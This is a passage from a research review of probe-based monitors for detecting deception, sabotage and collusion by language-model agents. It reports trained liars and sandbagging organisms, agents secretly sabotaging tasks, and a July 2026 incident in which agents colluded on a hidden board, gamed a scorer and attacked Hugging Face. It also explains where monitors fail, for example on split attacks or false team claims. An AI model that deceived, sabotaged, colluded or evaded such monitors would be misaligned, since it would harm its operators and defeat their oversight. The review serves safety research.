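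The new probe was still linear, and was trained on simple true and false statements, plus questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. The researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answer to each question and labelled them by factual correctness, so the obedient answer was labelled false. Because they designed this data to defeat the obedience test, the perfect score there is unsurprising, and the 0.976 on characters absent from the training data is better evidence. Other false cues probably remain, however. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

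*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of training instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. However, the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They advise developers to decide which kind of deception they fear most and build a probe for it. A 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, which *Telling FIBS* cites on the same point, suggests that models may represent deception along many linear directions, so a probe on one of them could miss some lies.

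### Models trained to lie

In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four detectors on lies that came from prompts and lies that came from training:

- **A judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro read the conversation, including the model's written reasoning but not its system prompt, and rated how likely it was that the model had lied.
- **Unrelated questions.** The researchers asked the model 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie. A classifier then used the probabilities the model gave to yes and no.
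- **An Apollo-style probe.** This scored the tokens of the answer itself.
- **A "Did you lie?" probe.** The researchers asked the model whether it had just lied and probed its activation at the word yes or no. They trained this probe on questions about which country a famous city is in, with prompts telling the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.

The test of prompted lies used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying for various reasons. It covered 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Detectors were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so chance is 0.5. On the typical model, the Apollo-style probe scored 0.84 and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.82. The judge scored above 0.9 on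 most models. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

The judge did much worse on models that answer without writing out their reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, it scored 0.52 to 0.60, while the Apollo-style probe scored 0.74 to 0.84. This is some of the clearest evidence that a probe can detect a lie from activations when the text doesn't reveal it.

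To study trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some secretly assumed that the user was a man or a woman, some deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English, and others invented academic citations or promoted themselves. All of them denied this when asked. To verify the hidden beliefs, the researchers kept only answers where the model's reasoning showed them. They also tested two kinds of organism in unfamiliar situations. For example, they asked a model that believed the user was a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, and it chose the feminine "allée".

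| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only lies that the written reasoning revealed.

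Balanced accuracy converts easily into something more concrete:

recall − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, meaning it flagged lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. For the "Did you lie?" probe, the gap was 30 points. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so the Apollo-style scores did distinguish lies from honest answers somewhat, but a threshold set on ordinary chat barely separated them.

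The two probes failed for different reasons. The researchers put the same secret about the user's gender in the system prompt of an ordinary Qwen model, without fine-tuning it. The Apollo-style probe was at chance on this model too, so it had never learned to recognise this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the lie harder for it to detect.

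Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still be useful alongside other auditing tools. This more modest use is the relevant one for a runtime monitor, which can be valuable without proving what the model believes.

### Larger probes and more data

FAR.AI's study reported a much more optimistic result in October 2026. Its dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. The researchers made most of the transcripts by taking an existing conversation and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by either yes or no. An honest answer followed by "no" is a falsehood, and so is a dishonest answer followed by "yes", so neither the first answer nor the word "no" is enough to infer the label. Models other than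 the ones being probed wrote nearly all the text. The researchers also balanced the transcripts for length and number of messages, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

The researchers trained four kinds of probe on six layers of each model. The simplest averages six linear probes, one per layer, and the second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. Both score a single token. The other two combine many tokens and all six layers. The covariance probe uses the average activation and how activations vary together across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer. For Qwen3.5-397B, the linear version has about 25,000 parameters, the covariance probe 3.2 million and the axial probe 7.3 million.

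**Turning an act into a lie.** An agent can sabotage a task without saying anything false. The researchers therefore add a question after each of the agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supply the answer "No", score it, then supply "Yes" and score that. The final score is the difference. If f is the probe's score and T the transcript so far,

contrast = f(T, "No") − f(T, "Yes")

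For a single linear probe w, the score difference equals w·(h_No − h_Yes), where h_No and h_Yes are the activations at the two answers. Anything in the transcript that shifts both activations equally cancels out, so if talk of crime adds 3 points to both scores, the difference stays the same. This addresses the problem Apollo reported, where the mere topic of deception set off alarms. The method also doesn't require the agent to choose to lie, because the researchers write both answers.

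**Sabotage by agents.** The first test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an office task. In half the runs, the agent also has secret instructions to do something harmful, such as send $5,000 to a stranger. The second test used 628 system-administration tasks from BashArena, with secret instructions to do things such as disable a firewall. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors that were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

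Recall at a 1% FPR differed by far more than those small gaps. The next table compares the covariance probe, Claude Haiku 5.5 as a text monitor, and the agent's own model reading its transcript, all on the same BashArena steps.

| Agent | AUROC, Haiku | AUROC, probe | Recall, Haiku | Recall, own model | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | no usable threshold | 66% |
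| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

Part of the probes' advantage comes from the text monitors' scoring, which uses whole numbers from 0 to 100. Some text monitors gave 100 to more than 1% of harmless steps, so no threshold could bring their FPR down to 1%. Probes rarely give two steps the same score. Text monitors sometimes do better than probes. On SHADE-Arena, with Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of dangerous steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. Text monitors would probably also have done better with access to the agent's reasoning, which FAR.AI withheld because future models may not write readable reasoning.

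The probe's 92% on BashArena is the most impressive figure in the study, because the setting has realistic hard negatives. Honest agents had to edit the firewall's list of permitted addresses in most tasks, and a few switched the firewall off while fixing a fault. Kimi K3 also seldom mentioned its secret task outside its reasoning, and did so far less often than the other two agents.

**The secret instructions remain in view.** The sabotaging agents had their orders in the system prompt, and the activations that the probes scored came from a model that could still see that prompt. The text monitors could not. Could the probes simply have detected the orders? The harmless examples include the steps each saboteur took before it began its secret task, which limits this explanation. For Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, 11,021 harmless steps came from honest runs and 5,875 from saboteurs that had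 not yet started. A detector that responded only to the orders would rank all dangerous steps above the first group and tie with the second, for an AUROC of

(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83

A probe that detected only the orders in the prompt would have zero recall at a 1% false positive rate, because over a third of the harmless steps would share the top score. The covariance probe caught 73% of dangerous steps at that rate, so it must have responded to the act as well. But the orders described the model's secret task, which surely made the act easier to recognise. A model that decided on sabotage by itself would have no such description in its prompt.

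The recall figures are also slightly inflated because the researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for testing. The 1% false positive rate applies to single steps, and an honest SHADE-Arena run had about 31 of them.

*AgentDecept* (2026) was less successful at a similar task. Its probe for falsified reports by tool-using agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of dangerous runs at an FPR of 2% on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at an FPR of 1%. If the scores for each class followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would give a recall of about 71% at a 1% FPR, so some neutral turns probably scored far higher than a bell curve would predict. The agents were Gemini models, whose activations are not public, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its activations. Because this second model only processed the transcripts,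 the high AUROC shows that much of the evidence of falsification was in the text.

### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

FAR.AI also tested lies that nobody could identify from the visible text, which is where probes should have their greatest advantage over text monitors.

In one test, a model answered a multiple-choice question the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then gave it a hint that favoured another answer and kept the cases in which it switched without mentioning the hint. On models with at least 9 billion parameters, except one small Nemotron model, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies at an FPR of 0% to 7%. In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model, but the researchers had discarded the 81% to 92% of answers that were neither clearly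 truthful nor clearly deceptive, which a deployed monitor would also have to score.

The hidden-goal test used seven of the AI Security Institute's model organisms and one that FAR.AI built. FAR.AI's organism promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, when its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, but it denies doing so. In the study's clearest demonstration, two organisms deny having the same goal, but only one of them is lying. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995 when the reasoning was removed.

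Results for the other organisms were less striking. The table compares the axial probe with a much simpler method, self-report, which means asking the model whether it answered truthfully and measuring how strongly it favours "no" over "yes".

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Probe recall at 2% FPR | Self-report recall at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
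| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median recall was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report. On these organisms, a probe with millions of parameters did little better than asking the model and checking its output probabilities. Self-report may be easier for a model to manipulate, but these organisms had not learned to do so.

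FAR.AI investigated the maths failure. In its reasoning, that organism tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, as though describing a fact about itself rather than a current aim. When the researchers put a real example of its underperformance earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw itself acting on it. If so, the low AUROC was due to incorrect labels rather than a fault in the probe.

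Bird Labs reports that when the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model organism behaved like an ordinary model, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The goal was still in the weights, but a monitor that probes for knowing falsehoods can't detect a goal the model isn't acting on in the current conversation.

### Why the June and October studies disagree

*Telling FIBS* describes its probes as highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. The two studies have seven organisms in common, and most of the disagreement has identifiable causes.

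**Probe capacity.** The "Did you lie?" probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94 when the comparison was honest answers to control questions. FAR.AI also scored the same answers with single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS, whose median AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers. The axial probe's larger design therefore accounts for 0.08 or 0.09 of the 0.19 gap when compared with the linear probe at the best of these layers, and for all of it when compared with the one at the worst.

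**Training data.** The remainder, up to about 0.11, may come from the data, the exact wording of the questions or the choice of honest answers. FAR.AI didn't separate these effects. The June probe was trained only on questions about cities, but variety may matter less than quantity. When FAR.AI held the number of training transcripts at 39,000, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.005.

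The June study reports balanced accuracy at a threshold carried over from ordinary chat, while the October study emphasises AUROC, which needs no threshold. A recall of 40% at a 2% false positive rate gives a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, only slightly better than the 0.65 of the "Did you lie?" probe. This comparison is rough because the questions and thresholds differ, but the two studies' results on how many trained liars a monitor would catch are much closer than their abstracts suggest.

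FAR.AI's results and the June study's can both be right because they come from different settings. FAR.AI got its best results on agents that follow secret instructions and leave evidence of it in the transcript, while the June study's worst results involve goals that exist only in the weights.

A crossed experiment would settle most of this. Researchers would train the single-layer probe and the axial probe separately on the city questions and on FIBS, then test all four combinations on the same model organisms and honest answers. They would fix thresholds beforehand on ordinary traffic and include self-report as a baseline. They would also need organisms made in a different way. Both teams made theirs by having a model imitate its own behaviour under a secret prompt, so the resulting lies may resemble prompted ones. Organisms whose hidden goals arise through reinforcement learning, without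 anyone writing them down, would be a harder and more relevant test.

### Consequences for a single steering vector

Wang, Zhang and Sun steered with deception vectors that capture the main axis of difference between activations under two prompts. One of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested was built in almost the same way, and its AUROC was 0.069 when truth and obedience conflicted. A vector that a red team finds this way will therefore probably respond partly to whether the model is obeying its instructions, even if it steers the model well.

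The best probe in that study was also a single direction, but it had better training data, so using a single direction isn't necessarily the fault. In FAR.AI's SHADE-Arena test, the linear probes had the highest recall of the four designs on Nemotron-3 Ultra, catching 45.6% of dangerous steps at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 29.1% for the covariance probe. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe did better, catching 64.5% compared with 16.4% for the linear probes. Developers can't tell in advance which will work better on a new model, so they have to test both.

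The FIBS data is public, so a red team with few examples of its own could use it to train a general probe for statements a model knows are false. The team could save its own transcripts for testing whether the probe detects the specific kind of deception that concerns them.

The yes-and-no contrast might also make some steering vectors usable as monitors. The developer would ask the model about its last action and compute v·(h_No − h_Yes), instead of scoring a single activation h as v·h. The effect of the system prompt would cancel to the extent that it shifts both activations equally. None of these studies tested this with a steering vector, but it needs no training and only two short extra passes through the model for each step.

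## How well probes detect agents seeking to coordinate with each other

Agents can collude without lying, for example by agreeing to approve each other's faulty code, so a deception probe may have nothing to detect. Researchers have therefore built probes for collusion itself. On familiar scenarios, these probes separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, but mostly by detecting that someone told the agents to collude.

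### Willingness, instruction and decision

Three different things can look like evidence that a model seeks to coordinate with other AIs against its operator's wishes.

| Evidence | Invented example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | In a quiz, a model answers that it would cover up another AI's mistakes | Whether it would do so at work |
| Instruction | A private message tells an agent to steer a committee toward a bad option | Whether the agent goes along |
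| Decision | The agent agrees to the scheme and starts arguing for the bad option | Whether the scheme succeeds |

A runtime monitor should detect an agent's decision to collude. Darm and Riccardi built their coordination direction from multiple-choice answers, which measure stated willingness, and a model may not act on those answers. Most collusion benchmarks tell some agents to collude and label those agents as the dangerous cases. These labels show which agents were instructed to collude, but an agent may refuse the instruction, and agents can also decide to collude when nobody has told them to.

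### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other in the cybersecurity test that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to share an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

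Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer and pooled their research on the board. One agent became a coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results would help the rest. This research led to the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents hoped would show them how the scorer worked.

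Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. METR found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the board's research would be broadly useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

METR worked from messages and transcripts, so its investigation does not show how a probe would have scored these agents, but it does show what a monitor would face. The closest thing to an instruction to collude was an invitation from other agents, which each agent received in the middle of its work. Nearly every agent on the board joined, so a monitor that looked for a few agents behaving differently from the rest would have had few honest agents for comparison.

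### Why a monitor may need to score the whole group

Each agent's part in a joint plan can look harmless. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack among several model instances. The attack evaded monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances were working together.

Combining agents' scores can also reveal a signal too weak to detect reliably in any one agent. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve and each colluder scores one standard deviation higher on average. At an FPR of 1%, a monitor that scores a single colluder catches it 9% of the time. Averaging the scores of four colluders halves the noise, which doubles the gap to two standard deviations and raises recall to 37%. With nine colluders, recall is 75%.

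This calculation assumes that the agents' scores vary independently and that we already know which agents to average. In practice the monitor has to search for them, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups of two or more. Searching more groups makes it more likely that one will look suspicious by chance, so the threshold has to rise.

### NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for testing such monitors. In its main part, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents are instructed to push the worse option and have a private channel in which to plan. The 50 scenarios range from medical ethics to military decisions.

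The researchers trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents and used it to score each agent's public messages. They tried five ways of combining the four agents' scores into one group score. The simplest takes the highest individual score. Another, called Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

The choice affects which group ranks as more suspicious. In an invented example, an honest group scores 3, 0, 0 and 0 because one agent is an outlier, and a group with two colluders scores 2, 2, 0 and 0. The highest score wrongly ranks the honest group as more suspicious, by 3 to 2. Deception Split ranks the groups correctly, giving the honest group 1.5 and the other 2. But if all four agents collude and each scores 2, Deception Split gives zero, so it would have been a poor choice for the July incident.

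Rose and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committee scenarios in all four models tested. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to six new kinds of task, including sabotage of code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news.

| Model | Highest score | Deception Split | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
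| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The last column overstates the performance a developer could expect, because a developer would have to choose a method before seeing the results. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere, as they had expected from their statistical theory. Results for single tasks also varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, the highest-score method had an AUROC of 1.00 on code review and 0.32 on sabotage of a software release pipeline, where it usually ranked honest groups as more suspicious than colluding ones.

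On Llama, the best recall on the new tasks was 38% at a nominal FPR of 1%. With only 36 honest runs, that threshold allowed no false alarms, and the data are consistent with a true FPR of up to about 8%. On Qwen3-32B, increasing the group from four agents to eight lowered the scores of the four methods that rely on the probe from 0.82–0.88 to 0.51–0.74.

In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk, using a code the two had agreed in private. Claude Sonnet, used as a text monitor, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs, even with examples of collusion to guide it. The best activation method reached 0.99 to 1.00 on every model. One method, which needs no probe direction, averages the cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of agents. It separated the runs perfectly on two models. However, the colluders still had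 their secret roles in their prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the hidden signalling.

In July 2026, a small replication on a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found only a faint signal. It used 200 prompts from NARCBench's committee scenarios, half with an instruction to collude. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66, which fell to 0.55 to 0.63 on scenarios absent from training. The latter figures are very noisy because each held-out scenario had only four prompts. A classifier that only counted words in the prompts clearly separated the two groups, so the probes failed to detect even the instruction to collude. This suggests that the small model, the small sample or the choice of a single token caused the poor result. The replication therefore provides little evidence about whether larger models represent collusion, but it shows that a developer cannot assume a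 perfect score on NARCBench will carry over to another model.

### Colluders compared with agents that refused

In NARCBench, every colluder receives an instruction to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe can separate the two groups by detecting the instruction alone. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it.

In the experiments, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. From some round on, colluders have a private brief with instructions to steer the group toward a target option without being noticed. Groups of two or more colluders also have a private channel. Refusers get the same brief and invitation, plus a sentence stating they have decided not to take part. Other harmless agents coordinate honestly in private or argue openly for the target. The monitor has access to the public messages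 and the activations behind them, but not to the briefs or the private channel.

The researchers compared three linear probes that differ only in their training examples. The published probe follows NARCBench and is trained to separate colluders from honest agents. The hard-negative probe adds the refusers and the other harmless lookalikes to the honest group. The decision probe is trained on a separate set of agents to separate those that joined from those that refused. All the agents in this set received the same brief and the same statement that the choice was theirs.

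| Test | Published probe | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the brief removed | not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, free choice: joiners against refusers | not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Recall at 1% FPR, before the vote | 6% | 86% | 19% to 45% |

The published probe could not tell colluders from refusers at all. Another published detector, AcMAS, did little better. It flags agents whose activations drift from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's re-implementation flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

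The hard-negative probe has an AUROC of 1.00, but a probe can separate the groups by detecting the brief and checking for the extra sentence in a refuser's prompt. When the researchers removed the brief and the private messages and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. On code review and on two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so some of the signal does not depend on the brief.

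Removing the brief also gives the probe an unfamiliar kind of input, which could explain part of the fall. Another result avoids this problem because it comes from episodes in which colluders received the brief but never acted on it, meaning they made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The hard-negative probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% when the colluders did act. The alarm also usually went off in the same round the brief arrived.

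### What the vote and the public record reveal

Scoring episodes after the vote can inflate results too. A successful collusion episode ends, by definition, with the colluders voting for the target. A rule that checks only for such a vote has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it. Language models that judged the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. According to Mohsin and Rahman, NARCBench scores its committee scenarios after the vote. For their own main results, they scored episodes before the vote and included failed attempts.

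The hard-negative probe had 86% recall, compared with 25% for the best text monitor. The probe's input contained far more evidence, because the private brief had shaped the activations it scored. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, and even a classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts.

An operator who can inspect the prompts can find the brief without a probe, so the probe is more useful when the operator cannot see the instruction, for example because an attacker has taken over an agent or hidden an order in a document that it reads. The invitations on the July message board were instructions of this kind. Over 90% of the active agents accepted, so an alarm whenever an agent received an invitation would have been useful, even if it did not show what the agent had decided.

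### Free choices

The decision probe comes closest to what a runtime monitor needs. Every agent in its training data had the same prompt, so it could not learn from the presence of the brief. It still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 when the brief was removed, which suggests that the activations behind the agents' public messages contained some information about their decisions.

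That signal is too weak to use as an alarm. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 gives a recall of about 7% at an FPR of 1%. With the brief left in place, the decision probe caught 19% of attempts. Adding harmless agents without a collusion brief to its training data raised this to 45%. Because those agents had no brief, the higher figure may again depend partly on the brief.

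Adding more examples of agents choosing to collude barely changed the probe's recall, whether the number rose from 160 to 674 or, under a looser definition of joining the collusion, from 214 to 1,802. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly, which is a serious fault in a system whose agents are supposed to work together. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe detects private agreement more than covert intent.

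### Collusion without an instruction

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into the model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders, with the brief removed, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. They then gave every agent the same honest prompt. The copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the other copy never did.

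The hard-negative probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data contained no fine-tuned models. It still reached 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the wording of a brief. The researchers think it mostly detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from.

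The probes are much less useful at a fixed threshold. At the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate in the main experiment, the hard-negative probe flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest fine-tuning and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the implanted goal. The test covered ten scenarios, and the fine-tuning used colluders' own replies, so the probe may have detected traces of their style.

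Probes have done badly on the harder test of detecting collusion that arises by itself. Shi, Zhang and Yang designed a task in which two agents must check each other's work, but a software fault stops them from sending enough of it to verify. Agents sometimes approve the work anyway. Rose and colleagues ran 480 rounds of this task and counted 229 as collusive. Three of their five methods performed at chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on episodes released by Shi and colleagues.

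These figures may understate what probes can do, because an agent that approves work without checking it could be showing poor judgement rather than colluding. In the released episodes, the agents discussed the arrangement openly, and a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89. Rose and colleagues, however, found open discussion in only two of their 229 collusive rounds.

### Removing and adding the collusion direction

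Mohsin and Rahman tested whether the model uses the direction that their hard-negative probe learned. When they removed it from the colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Removing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the learned direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text.

The removal result is the more encouraging one for monitoring. But a red team that searches for vectors by adding them, as Darm and Riccardi did, would probably have discarded this direction as a failed attack. The directions that make a model collude may therefore differ, at least in part, from those that are active when it colludes. The test on refusers was also demanding, because their prompts said that they had decided not to take part. Adding the direction to undecided agents might have a larger effect.

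### A false-alarm guarantee that failed on new wording

Mohsin and Rahman set the alarm threshold using conformal calibration, which guarantees an upper limit on the FPR if new harmless episodes resemble the old ones. Suppose a developer scores 999 harmless episodes and sets the threshold at the 990th-lowest score. A new harmless episode is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only ten of those lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

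The guarantee failed when the researchers reworded the prompts. Honest agents with a harmless private brief scored higher on wording absent from the probe's training data, so they no longer resembled the episodes used for calibration. Calibrating on wording the probe had not seen fixed this. For a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 1.0%, with a recall of 86%. For a target of 5%, the actual rate was 5.6%.

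Changing the task caused a similar problem. A probe from the committee task ranked code-review episodes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, but keeping the committee-task threshold raised the FPR from 1% to 2.5%. Applying the code-review probe and threshold to the committee task raised it to 4.0%. A developer can correct the threshold using only honest traffic from the new task, without examples of collusion. But deployed agents constantly meet new wording and new tasks, so developers would need to check the calibration regularly.

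### Finding coalitions by mutual information

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for groups of agents without training a probe for collusion. They measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's internal state reduces uncertainty about another's:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two agents are each in one of two equally likely states and always match, knowing one state reveals the other, and the mutual information is one bit. If their states are independent, it is zero. The method calculates mutual information for every pair of agents, uses the results as link strengths in a network, and divides the network where the links are weakest.

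In the first test, 12 very small neural networks learned to coordinate in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. The method separated one whole group from the others in four of five training runs and identified all six pairs in every run. It also tracked two agents that swapped groups partway through training, although the agents' rewards soon returned to their earlier level.

Berg and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the method merely detects similar behaviour. They trained 12 agents separately, teaching those in the same group to copy the same fixed rule. Agents in a group then gave the same answer 98.4% of the time, and ordinary clustering of their behaviour found three coalitions that did not exist. Mutual information showed no meaningful division when each agent received different random inputs, but it also produced the false coalitions when the agents received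 the same inputs.

This is a serious obstacle for monitoring, because deployed agents that work on the same project read many of the same files and messages. It also weakens the positive results. The coordinating agents could not observe one another, and those in each group received a shared signal in their input. After training, only that signal could link their internal states, so the method may just have identified which agents shared an input.

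The language-model test used short written descriptions of four people, not interacting agents. Berg and colleagues gave these to a model with 0.6 billion parameters and compared its activations at the four names. The method recovered the teams described in the text. When the stated teams conflicted with who was working with whom, it grouped people by stated team. Colluding agents could presumably exploit this by claiming to be on different teams. Berg and colleagues present the method as a way to select groups for closer inspection and say that it cannot detect collusion or intent by itself.

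### What remains untested about a coordination steering direction

None of these studies built a monitor from a direction that makes a model side with other AIs. The closest evidence is Rose and colleagues' comparison of ways to find the probe direction. The figures are average AUROCs on the six new kinds of task and blackjack, across all five ways of scoring a group.

| Model | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Main axis of paired differences |
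|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The mean difference, the usual steering direction, did clearly worse than logistic regression on two models, slightly worse on one and slightly better on one. The main axis of paired differences, the kind of vector that Wang, Zhang and Sun used to steer a model into lying, was close to chance on three of the four. One of the five scoring methods ignores the probe direction, so averages across the methods understate the differences between directions. All these directions came from agents with and without an instruction to collude, and the researchers did not test whether the directions can steer a model.

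A direction trained on multiple-choice questions, like Darm and Riccardi's, may have an advantage because its training examples don't need secret instructions, so it cannot learn to detect those instead of collusion. But it might respond to any favourable mention of other AIs, or to ordinary teamwork. It might also reflect only what a model says about collusion, and be unrelated to what the model does.

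Researchers could test this with modest hardware, because Mohsin and Rahman have published their episodes and code and ran their whole study on two ordinary graphics cards. They would build a coordination direction for Qwen3-14B from quiz questions and confirm that it steers the model. They would then use the direction to score the agents that had a free choice, before the vote and with the brief removed, and check whether those that joined score higher than those that refused. The decision probe provides a baseline. They should also score the honest coordinators, since a monitor that flags them would raise alarms whenever a team of agents works together normally.

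## False alarms, rare events and the cost of monitoring every exchange

Most tests of probes use similar numbers of dangerous and harmless cases. In deployment, dangerous cases can be so rare that almost all of a probe's alarms are false, even if its test results were excellent.

### A million exchanges, ten of them dangerous

Suppose a model handles a million exchanges, ten of which are dangerous, and a probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the probe catches 9.5 of the dangerous exchanges and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 800 hours to review them all.

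The calculation is easier with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an exchange is dangerous are about 1 to 100,000, and an alarm multiplies them:

odds after an alarm = odds before × recall / FPR

Here the multiplier is 95, which brings the odds that an alarm is real to about 1 to 1,050. Better recall would hardly help, since even perfect recall would add only half a real alarm. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would make about 1% of alarms real, and making half of them real would require an FPR of about 0.001%. To show that the FPR was that low, a developer would need to run the monitor on about 300,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

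Adding a second check is usually a more practical way to raise the odds that an alarm is real. Suppose a language model reviews every alarm with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it passes on about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms and 8.55 of the 9.5 real ones. About 8% of the remaining alarms are real, and a person can review them all in nine hours.

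The probe and the language model that checks its alarms are unlikely to make independent errors, because a novelist's plan for a fraud could fool both. If the language model confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and only 0.4% of the remaining alarms would be real.
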